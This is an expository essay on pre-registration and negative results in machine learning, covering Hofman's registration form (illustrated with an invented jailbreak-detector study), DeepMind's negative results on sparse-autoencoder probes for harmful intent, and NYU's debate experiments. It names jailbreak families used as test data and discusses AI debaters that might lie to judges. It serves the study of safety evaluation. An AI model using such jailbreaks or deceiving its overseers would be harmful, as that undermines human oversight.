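Chandra, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *On Initial Pools for Deep Active Learning*, tried to reduce the number of images that people must label to train a classifier. In active learning, a model trains on a small labelled pool, selects more images for people to label, and repeats the process. Researchers usually choose the first pool at random. Chandra's team predicted that choosing it deliberately, for example by picking images that were difficult for another model, would lower the error, and that this advantage would shrink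 in later rounds.

On three of the four datasets, all the starting pools led to similar final accuracy. On the fourth, CIFAR-100, one method did nearly the opposite of what Chandra and colleagues had predicted. Pools chosen by a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress and reconstruct images, started about 11 percentage points behind the others and finished ahead in six of seven configurations. The researchers treated this as a lead for future work and described the study as inconclusive.

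"Inconclusive" seems right, partly because the researchers did less than they had planned. They ran each experiment three times instead of five and tested seven of the ten selection methods, for lack of time and computing power. They also replaced two of the registered ways of choosing images with a newer, probably stronger one, which left the original two untested. They reported all of these changes, as well as a control they had added in which the later examples were random.

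In *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) predicted that a simulated robot would cope better with unfamiliar conditions, such as longer legs, if the connections in its neural network shared a small number of learning rules. These rules change the strength of the connections while the robot moves around. An earlier system had a separate rule for every connection. The idea of sharing rules came from biology, where the genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain.

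The networks with shared rules hardly learned anything. On the standard version of a four-legged walking task, none averaged a distance above 3, compared with 928 for separate rules. The experiment therefore couldn't test how a robot with shared rules would cope with longer legs, because it couldn't walk on its normal ones.

To find out why, Palm and colleagues then departed from their plan, in a section they labelled post-hoc. Changing the training algorithm raised the score to 555. This improvement ruled out the worst bugs, but the score was still well short. Meanwhile, Risi and another researcher, Pedersen, had succeeded with a different method. They started with separate rules and repeatedly merged similar ones, and the networks coped better with unfamiliar conditions. So the hypothesis may well be right, and the negative result concerns one way of training.

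*Playing Atari with Hybrid Quantum-Classical Reinforcement Learning* (Lockwood and Si, 2021) proposed using an ordinary neural network to convert the screen of a video game into data that a quantum circuit could process. Lockwood and Si tried 12 hybrid designs on two games and none learned at all, according to *A Survey on Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They blamed the small size of the hybrids, which had about 10,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about a million in the conventional network.

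Three years later, *A quantum-classical reinforcement learning model to play Atari games* (2024), by another team, described a hybrid that solved Pong and performed about as well as a conventional network on Breakout. The team contrasted this with an earlier finding, apparently Lockwood and Si's, that such hybrids could not learn Atari games. Rescaling the rewards and adjusting one learning rate had made a notable difference. Lockwood and Si had not claimed that hybrids can't play Atari games, but anyone who read their 2021 result that way would have been wrong.

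### After the workshops

The organisers judged the 2020 workshop a success. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues cited a number of requests to repeat it when they proposed the next one in *The pre-registration workshop*. They also gave the 2020 authors a panel to discuss their experience. According to the abstract of NeurIPS's *Opening remarks* (2021), the talk would summarise the positive and negative results so far. The requests show that people liked the format, but finding out whether the format changed the results would require comparing the outcomes of all 23 papers with those of similar unregistered papers, as researchers have done in psychology.

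The format does not seem to have spread quickly. Anders Søgaard and colleagues wrote in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) that the 2019 and 2021 workshops seemed to have led to neither publications nor a change in practice. But the 2021 workshop did publish proceedings, which have a *Preface* by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues (2022). On practice, Søgaard and colleagues cited Gundersen's 2021 complaint that no AI venue supported pre-registration. These remarks are too old to show whether any main machine learning venue offers registered reports in 2025 or 2026.

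### A form for predictive models

Researchers can also pre-register a study without waiting for conferences to change. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, by Jake Hofman and colleagues, introduces a short form for studies that measure how well a model predicts something.

Researchers in such studies usually divide their data into training, validation and test sets. They fit candidate models to the training set, compare them on the validation set, and use the test set once, at the end, to estimate how the chosen model will perform on new cases. If they adjust the model after a poor test score and test again, the new score will tend to be too high because they have started to fit the model to the test set.

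How researchers define a problem can mislead readers even if nobody uses the test set early. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how often a social media post will be shared. A model that predicts whether a post will be shared at least ten times can be almost 100% accurate, mainly because very few posts are. A model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first and describe sharing as highly predictable.

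The form has two parts because it would be unreasonable to ask researchers to name their final model in advance. In part A, which they complete before training, they specify the problem, the data and the measure of success. They can then try as many models as they like. They complete part B after choosing a model but before testing it, and must state whether they have already had access to the test data. At this stage they may change their answers to part A if they report the changes.

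Here is the form filled in for an invented test of a jailbreak detector. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse, and the detector is meant to flag such prompts before the model answers.

| Part | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| A | Research question | Can the detector flag jailbreaks that use methods absent from its training data? |
| A | Outcome to predict | Whether a prompt is a jailbreak, meaning that a named model gives a harmful answer in at least one of five attempts. Two people judge the answers. |
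| A | Features | The text of the prompt only |
| A | Training data | 20,000 prompts from before 1 March, covering 30 families of attack such as role-play and encoded text. Five families serve for validation. |
| A | Test data | 2,000 jailbreaks from 20 new families and 20,000 ordinary prompts. An outside team collects them after 1 March and keeps them. |
| A | Transformations | Remove exact duplicates |
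| A | Metric | Share of jailbreaks caught, with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts in the validation data |
| A | Baseline | A general language model, asked whether the prompt is a jailbreak. The team spends as many hours improving this question as it spends tuning the detector. |
| A | Anything else | The detector fails if it beats the baseline by less than five percentage points, or flags more than 2% of ordinary test prompts. |
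| B | Method | A small language model fine-tuned as a classifier, the best of six on the validation data |
| B | Training | Average of three runs from different random starts, with all settings and the computing budget listed |
| B | Earlier access to test data | None |
| B | Secondary analyses | Share caught in each family, and among prompts not in English |
| B | Changes to part A | Removed 300 training prompts with wrong labels |

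If the detector catches 94% of jailbreaks in validation but only 71% in the test, while the baseline catches 74%, the detector has failed. The researchers could add some of the new attacks to the training data and perhaps reach 90% on the rest by the next day. They should report the new result too, but only as exploratory work.

The original form has no field for the result that would count as a failure, so researchers have to put this under "anything else". Hofman's team gives an example about survival on the *Titanic*, in which a random 20% of the passengers form the test set. A random split would be a mistake for jailbreaks, because people copy them and change a few words, so near-identical prompts would end up in both the training and the test data. The form doesn't prevent this mistake, but a reader could spot it from the entry.

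### Six students try the form

Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the form in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey, with 12 possible outcome variables and 24 possible predictors. Several had to be reminded to commit to a choice. Hofman's team thinks some would otherwise have tried both classification and regression and kept whichever performed better in training. One student had registered a plan to replace missing values with the average and kept to it despite later preferring the most common value.

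The researchers then asked what the students would do if the test score was lower than expected. Three described steps that would reuse the test data, such as changing the model's settings and checking whether the score improved. Without full reporting, this would have defeated the purpose of the form they had just completed. Two of the three thought they should be able to keep updating their registration.

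Five of the six students saw benefits in the form. The study can't show that the form makes published scores more accurate, because it had so few students, no comparison group and researchers on hand to remind them. It also left out the question about baselines, although Hofman's team lists neglected baselines among the main reasons why new methods look better than they are. The study is better evidence of how easily trained researchers can misunderstand registration, since half of the students misunderstood it right after an explanation.

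Hofman and colleagues concede that careful researchers may be more likely to pre-register and that some studies go unpublished, both familiar problems in medicine and psychology. A plan can also commit researchers to a poor measure or to unrepresentative data. Hofman and colleagues expect registration to help most where new data are hard to get. If a system in daily use performs worse than its test suggested, its operators will eventually find out. With a jailbreak detector, however, they might find out only after attackers have got past it.

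Jessica Hullman, one of Hofman's co-authors, was blunter in a blog post, *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*. She had "major misgivings" about treating public registration as a guarantee, and called it "still an honor system". She hoped researchers would use the form to catch their own mistakes, the use the study seems to support best.

### Objections from language research

Søgaard and colleagues present the case for and against registration in natural-language processing (NLP) as a dialogue between Zeny, who is in favour, and Socart, who has doubts. They assume that reviewers assess each plan, as in a registered report.

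Socart objects that much of the research is exploratory. He cites a study of a language model trained on many languages, which found that knowledge transferred best between languages with similar structures. He argues that the researchers could hardly have known in advance which differences between languages would matter. Zeny replies that exploratory work would not have to register, and that the researchers could at least have listed the differences they intended to examine. Socart also worries that registration would become a badge of honour and push students towards confirmatory work, which Zeny would welcome.

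Zeny's argument is stronger as long as registration stays optional for exploratory work. Palm's paper shows that registered and exploratory work can appear in the same publication if the authors label each. Socart's worry about the badge would be much more convincing if a conference required registration for every paper.

Socart next objects that it is harder to prove that a technique doesn't help with a task than that it can. One setting in which the technique helps is enough to prove that it can, but a researcher who wants to prove that it doesn't would have to rule out every version of the technique, every model and every dataset. Socart suspects that this explains the shortage of negative papers in NLP, and that reviewers may be right to hold such papers to a higher standard. Zeny admits that registration wouldn't make a general negative any easier to establish. She claims only that reviewers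 who judge a plan before the results exist can't hold a negative outcome against it.

Socart is right about general negatives, as the later success at Pong illustrates. But a negative result about a particular method, model and dataset needs no more evidence than the corresponding positive one, and it is often what people need to know. A company considering a jailbreak detector wants to know whether it works on the company's own model, and success in one other setting is weak evidence that it does. Zeny makes the related point that researchers often overstate the generality of the positive results they publish.

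Socart argues that if conferences go on preferring positive results, researchers will register only hypotheses they already expect to succeed, and the literature will fill up with small, predictable improvements. Zeny replies that accepting papers before the results are known removes the penalty for failure. The record in psychology supports her, since registered reports there confirm their first hypothesis less than half the time. The workshop papers weren't limited to safe hypotheses either. Liu's team chose the cerebellum partly because they thought either result would be interesting.

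Part of the objection still holds. Bertinetto and his co-organisers told authors to make "compelling arguments from theory or past published evidence", and reviewers who follow that standard may turn down a strange idea because it looks unlikely to work. The workshops also offered little prestige, so they attracted people who could risk a failure. Under plain registration, where a conference still accepts or rejects papers after seeing the results, Zeny's answer doesn't apply.

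Registration could also make it easier to claim an idea without doing the work. Socart imagines two researchers, Ann and Bob, with the same idea. Bob quickly registers a plan, Ann gives up because he was first, and Bob never completes the study. Registries can avoid this by letting authors keep their plans private until they publish. But private plans don't help two teams discover they are doing the same work, and if an author never releases a plan, readers can't ask what happened to the study.

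### Registering after a secret run

The hardest objection to answer is that researchers can secretly run an experiment before registering it, which is especially easy to do in computing. Socart gives the example of Hippocrates, who examines ten wounded soldiers with two hypotheses in mind, that the heart is the seat of compassion and that the brain is the seat of reason. He finds support only for the second and registers only that one. It then looks like a successful prediction, and the failure of the first goes unreported.

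If a researcher registers a prediction after testing on the same benchmark questions, a false gain of several percentage points can look like a confirmed prediction. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and a researcher tries 20 changes that have no real effect on a benchmark of 500 questions. Chance alone moves each score by about two percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will be about 74% on average. The researcher registers that version, runs it on the same 500 questions and gets 74% again. On 500 new questions, it should fall back to about 70%. Real variants of a model share many errors, so the false gain would usually be smaller.

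Zeny replies that researchers should register before they collect the data. Socart points out that this would allow only one registered study per dataset, and few NLP papers introduce a new one. Zeny answers that the field relies too much on old benchmarks anyway and would benefit from new tests. That is a good argument for collecting new data, but in making it Zeny concedes that registration can't rule out a secret run on an existing benchmark.

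Weaker safeguards are still worth having. Hofman's form includes a question about earlier access to the test data, so a researcher who hides a trial run has to lie rather than just omit it. One of the six students suggested automatic, time-stamped logs of data preparation and training. These would make concealment harder, though a researcher could still run the first attempt on another machine.

Registered reports also reduce the motive to cheat. Authors who expect acceptance whatever they find gain less from knowing the result in advance, although a positive paper may still attract more attention. Plain registration increases that motive, because a result that appears to have been predicted has more credibility than it would otherwise. Both formats allow preliminary work. Liu's team disclosed early experiments suggesting that one of their features might help, so readers can take that into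 account.

Søgaard and colleagues propose that conferences require registration only where a false positive would have serious consequences. Reviewers could reject an unregistered confirmatory paper on a medical or legal decision system, for example, but most other NLP research would not need to be registered. Tests of safety methods would seem to qualify when a company relies on them to decide whether to release a model.

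Elsewhere, Søgaard's team argues, other researchers can repeat experiments quickly and correct mistakes at little cost. The team accepts that this is less true of training very large language models, and suggests that such work should perhaps have to register too. There is also less risk that researchers will secretly run these experiments first and then register the results as predictions, because few teams could afford to train a very large model twice.

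## DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a forum post called *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a tool for breaking down a language model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. The team, like many other interpretability researchers, had put much of its effort into them. But SAEs did worse on a practical safety task than linear probes, which are much simpler, and the team decided to work mainly on other things.

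### Probes and autoencoders

When a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). In Gemma 2 9B, the model used in most of these experiments, each list has about 3,500 numbers. Together, the numbers hold a lot of information about the prompt, but a single number rarely represents one idea and may rise for several unrelated topics.

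To build a linear probe, researchers collect examples with and without some property, such as harmful intent, and record the model's activations on each. They then fit one weight per activation so that the weighted sum is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. The method requires labelled examples, so researchers have to know in advance which property they are looking for.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a small neural network that learns to rewrite a list of activations **x** as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

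**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ

Each **d** is a direction in the space of activations. Each *z*, called a latent, measures how much of that direction is present. The SAEs in these experiments had from about 16,000 to a million latents, nearly all zero for any given token. In the standard version, training minimises ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁, where **x̂** is the reconstruction. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises the total size of the latents, and λ sets the balance. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, mentions early SAEs for images, whose latents responded to features such as edges.

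Researchers found latents for DNA sequences and legal terms in language models, and later trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4. If every latent matched a concept that the model uses, people could search the list for dangerous concepts without guessing them beforehand. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, thinks many of his colleagues were excited about SAEs because they hoped for such an exhaustive check, which he calls "enumerative safety".

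But nobody has a list of the true concepts to compare the latents with, so researchers judged SAEs mostly by indirect measures, such as how accurately they reconstruct the activations. Smith and colleagues wanted a more direct test. They reasoned that if SAEs will one day help detect deception, they should already do something useful that simpler methods can't.

### Detecting harmful intent

The task was to tell from a model's activations whether the user wanted to cause harm. A prompt counted as harmful even if it contained a jailbreak that got the model to comply. Asking how many words were in a dangerous request counted as harmless.

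Smith and colleagues trained the probes on one collection of prompts and tested them on another with different sources and different tricks.

| | Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | "AIM", a role play, a "cocky genius" character, and an adversarial suffix | "Evil confidant" and a prompt by the jailbreaker Pliny |
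| Harmless twists | Count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The researchers expected linear probes to do at least as well as SAE probes on familiar data, because a linear probe learns from labelled examples of the property, while an SAE learns its latents without labels. On the shifted data, they expected sparse probes, which use only a few latents, to do better. A linear probe can pick up any quirk that separates the two training sources, such as the style of a particular jailbreak. They thought a probe limited to a few latents for danger or violence would have less opportunity to do so.

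The DeepMind team scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (the AUROC), so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. A probe using a single latent could not fit the training data. A sparse probe using about 20 latents fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on new prompts from the same sources, but it did distinctly worse on the shifted data, the opposite of the prediction.

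The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a collection the team had released, and had not been trained on the model's own replies in conversations. The researchers suspected that this put the SAEs at a disadvantage, so they fine-tuned them on such conversations, which closed about half the gap.

The researchers also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, and the results help explain the rest of the gap. These probes scored less than 0.002 below probes on the original activations for new prompts from familiar sources, but 0.048 below them on the shifted set. On that set, the probe on the originals misordered roughly one pair of prompts in a thousand, and the probe on the reconstruction about one in twenty. So the SAE had discarded information that hardly mattered for prompts from familiar sources but did matter for the shifted set. Restricting the probe to a few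 latents can't be the whole problem, since this probe could use the entire reconstruction.

The linear probe scored 0.999, which left almost no room for sparse probes to do better. The experiment could therefore detect a disadvantage of SAEs but was very unlikely to detect an advantage, even if they have one on harder tasks.

SAEs did help the researchers find flaws in their datasets. Among the latents that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca, they noticed one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by treating any question as harmless. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe as well. The comparison therefore understates what the SAE contributed, although the researchers thought they could plausibly have found the flaws without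 it, given more time.

### What the failure is evidence of

Smith and colleagues offered several explanations and couldn't choose between them. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts, or the SAE may have missed some of the concepts that matter. Its latents may also represent quirks of the data as readily as the real signal. The researchers were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

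That doubt was Marks's main objection. He wrote that even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into understandable concepts, sparse probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones. In his view, the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. He thought a fairer test would have people read what the latents represent and remove the irrelevant ones from the probe.

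Neel Nanda, a senior member of the DeepMind team, replied that if researchers justify SAEs on practical grounds, SAEs should work on tasks people care about, and that a large gap suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts. His reply is a convincing reason not to use these SAEs to classify prompts. But Marks seems right that the experiment is weak evidence about whether SAEs find the concepts a model uses.

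The team based its decision on more than this one experiment. The post cautions that "no individual negative result is a strong update", because nobody yet knows which tasks suit SAEs. Nanda said he had changed his mind because of several failed applications, a growing list of technical defects, and the small number of successes, most of which seemed contrived or involved discovery. The post also cites other groups' disappointing results in using SAEs to remove knowledge from models, steer them and detect deception.

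### How better baselines removed the gains

Much of the supporting evidence came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), which tested probes on 113 datasets. The tasks ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. This evidence isn't fully independent of the DeepMind post, since both involved Rajamanoharan and Nanda and relied mainly on Gemma Scope.

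A few months earlier, the group had published a favourable post on the same idea, based on about 60 datasets. SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of comparisons and in 35% of those with very little training data, and the group recommended them as a useful addition to the toolkit. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe how these advantages disappeared as they improved the comparison.

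One apparent advantage of SAE probes, on datasets with many wrong labels, arose because the researchers had picked whichever method scored best on the test data. Adding a sixth method to five can't lower the best test score, so even a useless method can seem to help. When the researchers chose by validation score instead, as someone using probes in practice would have to, they couldn't reliably tell when the SAE probe would be better.

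Kantamneni and colleagues build this rule into their main comparison, which they call the "quiver of arrows". They take five standard methods, choose the best for each dataset on validation data, and record its test score. Then they add SAE probes to the five and repeat the process. With plentiful, balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.

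Kantamneni's team had expected that, but hoped SAE probes would do better in difficult conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and mislabelled up to half of the examples. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression, the standard linear probe.

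In one of those eight tasks, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test prompts into French, its score dropped to 0.64, because the latent had matched the English words rather than the concept and did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Another advantage of SAE probes depended on a weak baseline. Researchers at Anthropic had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset when they summarised each latent by its highest value anywhere in the prompt. They had summarised the raw activations in the same way, but a single raw activation usually has no meaning of its own, so its highest value isn't very informative. When Kantamneni's team pooled the latents over the whole prompt, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. They then built a linear probe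 that learns which tokens to attend to, and the share fell to 8.7%, a drop of about six or seven of the 60 datasets in this comparison.

Logistic regression also exposed the dataset flaws that the researchers had found with SAEs. They had used one latent to find wrong labels in CoLA, a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. With another, they had found that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI writing more often ended with a full stop. To find the same flaws with logistic regression, they examined which text it responded to most strongly. SAEs were still more convenient because people could look up existing descriptions of the latents. A single latent was also better than logistic regression at classifying the mislabelled CoLA sentences correctly.

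Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines. They could have stopped after any of the encouraging results and published an honest paper in favour of SAEs, with correct calculations but a weak baseline. They knew of only two earlier studies in which SAEs had failed to help on a practical task. Such a small number for a popular method suggests publication bias, but it may be that few people had compared SAEs with a good alternative.

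### Checks with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual measures could detect a bad SAE. They first used artificial data made from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input fairly well while missing most of the directions that make it up.

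For real language models, where the true directions are unknown, the team built SAEs with restricted training. One version kept the dictionary fixed at random directions. Another kept the encoder, which determines what each latent responds to, fixed at random values. In a "soft-frozen" version, the dictionary started with random directions, and each could move only a limited distance during training.

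The soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched normal ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a language model could describe their latents, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts inside the model. These results don't show that random SAEs are as good as trained ones, because the soft-frozen SAEs still had a lot of room to learn. Their directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees, a large change in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions.

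The stricter versions did worse on most measures. With a fully random dictionary, one type of SAE explained 58% of the variation instead of 85%, and another scored about 0.6 for editing facts instead of just over 0.7. The exception was probing, where a probe that used the single best latent reached 0.70 with a random dictionary, the same as a normal SAE at that setting, and 0.65 with a random encoder. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Picking the best one afterwards has much the same effect as trying many analyses and reporting the best.

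They describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That seems fair. The experiments show that good scores on the standard measures were weaker grounds for investing in SAEs than they appeared, but they don't show that trained SAEs have learned nothing.

### Where sparse autoencoders have worked

The best counterexample on a similar task is a system described in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which finds names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to an AI agent run by the Japanese company Rakuten. For privacy reasons, the researchers had to train their probes on synthetic messages, but the probes had to work on real ones in English and Japanese. SAE probes generalized from synthetic to real messages considerably better than probes on raw activations, and better than the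 attention-based probes that had removed much of the SAE probes' advantage in Kantamneni's experiments. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

Goodfire knew of the DeepMind post and was surprised by its own result. It suggested several reasons for the difference: the shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger, the SAE had a smaller dictionary relative to the model, and the probes had to label individual tokens instead of whole prompts. Much of the text was Japanese, and on English text alone SAE probes did not outperform ordinary ones.

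Goodfire develops interpretability tools commercially, so it had an interest in a positive result. It also tried several kinds of classifier for each method and kept the best, though it reported one comparison that used the same kind for both. A small language model that the team fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes on one measure of accuracy and beat them on another. The result is good evidence that SAE probes can beat other probes under some conditions, which the DeepMind team had never denied, but weaker evidence that a company needs SAE probes.

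Other researchers defend SAEs as a way to find things nobody has thought to look for. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) accepts that they don't beat other methods when labelled data are available, but considers discovery without labels their clearest advantage. *Position* likewise urges researchers to use them to discover unknowns. The question marks in Alpaca are a small example of such a discovery. But SAEs need to be compared with baselines on discovery too. Marks had run an exercise in which teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective, and he acknowledged that ordinary semantic search of the training data was a good alternative to SAEs there.

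### What a registered plan would have settled

The DeepMind researchers stated their prediction in the post, but they hadn't registered it, and they made many of their choices along the way.

| Choice | What the team did | What a plan could have fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Tried many, then chose some for variety, strength and length | The list, or a rule for choosing it |
| Data cleaning | Removed quirks that the latents had revealed | Which checks to run, with scores before and after cleaning |
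| Place to probe | Compared layers and positions in the prompt | A choice based on validation data alone |
| Type of SAE | Fine-tuned new ones after disappointing results | The original SAEs as the main test, with later ones as exploratory |
| Sparse probe | Used between 1 and 50 latents, selected in two ways | One primary size and method |
| Success | Beating the linear probe, or "coming close while being non-trivially different" | How close is close enough |

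Most of this flexibility gave SAEs extra chances to succeed by luck, which can't explain why every version fell short. Pre-registration would therefore have added less credibility here than to a positive result. It might have mattered more for the linear probe, whose placement the team also tuned, but a score of 0.999 on 3,850 unfamiliar prompts leaves little doubt that the probe worked.

A plan would have helped more with interpreting the failure. Nanda said afterwards that he would have been happy with sparse probes that did slightly worse than linear ones. If the team had set a margin in advance, say 0.01, readers would have known what counted as slightly worse. While drafting the plan, the team could also have run the linear probe alone on a separate set of unfamiliar prompts. If it had scored close to 1, the team could have looked for a harder task before testing its prediction.

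Review before the experiment might also have helped. Marks raised his objection only after the results were public. In a registered report, a reviewer with his views could have asked the team to explain why a perfect SAE should win, or to add the test he considered fairer.

### A forum post and its influence

Smith and colleagues described their post as research notes that they "didn't consider a good fit for turning into a paper". The team's first progress update had also collected early findings, replications and negative results that "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper". DeepMind vets what its researchers publish, but the reason the team gave was the form of the material. That is plausible, because the main experiment covered one concept in one model and the rest of the post was a set of loosely related technical notes.

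A negative result on the same subject could pass peer review. Kantamneni and colleagues published theirs in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues. They used many more datasets than DeepMind did, and added a second model and a new method of comparison. A team that has decided to leave a subject has little reason to do that extra work, and without an informal outlet DeepMind might never have published the harmful-intent experiment.

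The informal format had drawbacks. The post went out with "TODO" notes in place of links, and it charted the sparse probes' scores without listing the numbers. But readers could question the researchers directly, and the forum's curators promoted the post partly because it reported negative results. One commenter recalled that his own group had compared simple probing methods in 2023 and found that linear probes classify well but mostly fit spurious patterns. Those results had appeared only as one figure in a longer paper, and he now thought they should have been a separate paper.

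The post reflects a change in the team's own work, but there is little sign that it turned other groups away from SAEs. In December 2025, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, all of whom worked at Google and most of whom had contributed to the post, released a much larger collection of SAEs and related tools. They wrote in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) that they were responding to "a surge of recent work using SAEs". Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeated that the team had given basic research on such tools a lower priority. Even so, the release involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, according to a company statement in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*.

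Korznikov's team cited DeepMind's post among its reasons for testing SAEs against random baselines, and Goodfire discussed it when explaining its own findings. But both groups might have done the same without it. The post also appeared within weeks of Kantamneni's paper, so it would be hard to separate their effects even if interest in SAEs had fallen. A group saying it had dropped or redesigned a project because of the post would be better evidence of its influence.

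The datasets from Kantamneni's study have had a more visible influence. Researchers still trying to improve SAEs now measure their progress on its 113 probing tasks, even though SAEs failed in that study. For example, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) reports how well its SAEs perform on these tasks, averaged over five training runs.

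## Debate experiments that first found no benefit

In 2022, researchers at New York University (NYU) published two null results on a safety method called debate. They kept working on debate, unlike DeepMind's team, which published its negative results on sparse autoencoders as it turned to other work. A year later, some of the NYU researchers reported that debate did help.

In a debate, two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either picks an answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on questions that people can't check themselves. Suppose an AI system claims that a 10,000-line program has no back door. A person can't read all of it, but a second system could point to one suspicious line, and the person would only have to check that line. The method relies on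 lies being easier to refute than to tell. Training AI systems to win debates should make them more honest if this is true, but could make them better liars if a liar can confuse the judge.

### Two null results

Researchers testing debate need questions that are hard for judges but have known answers. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, the NYU group (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice set about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The group hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

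The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to read the story. The paper shows the overall results in a chart and gives exact accuracies for three sets of questions, grouped by how the researchers chose the wrong answer.

| What judges saw | Accuracy across the three groups |
|---|---|
| Story only | 62.5% to 70.2% |
| Story and quotations | 72.3% to 74.0% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 67.7% to 71.7% |

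In all three groups, judges did best in the middle condition, with the quotations and no arguments. If the researchers had compared only the first and last rows, they would have seen improvements of one to five percentage points and might have written a paper in favour of debate.

This null result was fairly informative because a benefit of several percentage points would probably have been visible in a sample this large. Three workers judged each question in each condition, and the released data cover 1,472 questions, so each condition had at least 4,400 judgements.

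Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments hadn't helped because the writers worked independently and never answered each other. Distrust may also have contributed, since 21 of the 91 judges who completed a survey said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them. The researchers thought the time limit was artificial, but varying it between 60 and 120 seconds in a pilot had made almost no difference. They called their study "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness of such a set-up".

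Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues next tested whether the earlier arguments had failed to help judges because they lacked replies. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they had new writers add a counter-argument to each of those arguments. They hired 32 judges, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, and allowed up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% after also reading the counter-arguments. When the researchers changed the payments to encourage judges to abstain if unsure, final accuracy was 66.7% without arguments and 64.7% with them.

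None of these differences was statistically significant, but with only 16 judges the test could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers checked whether poor writing explained the result. They rated the arguments and counter-arguments above seven out of ten on average and found that at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the other side. They suspected that some questions were a bad fit for debate, such as those about a story's mood, where a reader could defend either answer.

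The paper concluded that for reading-comprehension questions "debate is not a helpful format". This conclusion was too broad, because every judge in the experiment could look at the story.

### Hiding the story from the judge

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), by a team that included two of the earlier researchers, used the same set of questions but changed most of the conditions. Judges saw none of the story except short quotations that software had verified as accurate. Most of the debaters came from NYU's competitive debate team. Judges could question them and continue the debate as long as they liked, but each round slightly lowered the judge's score.

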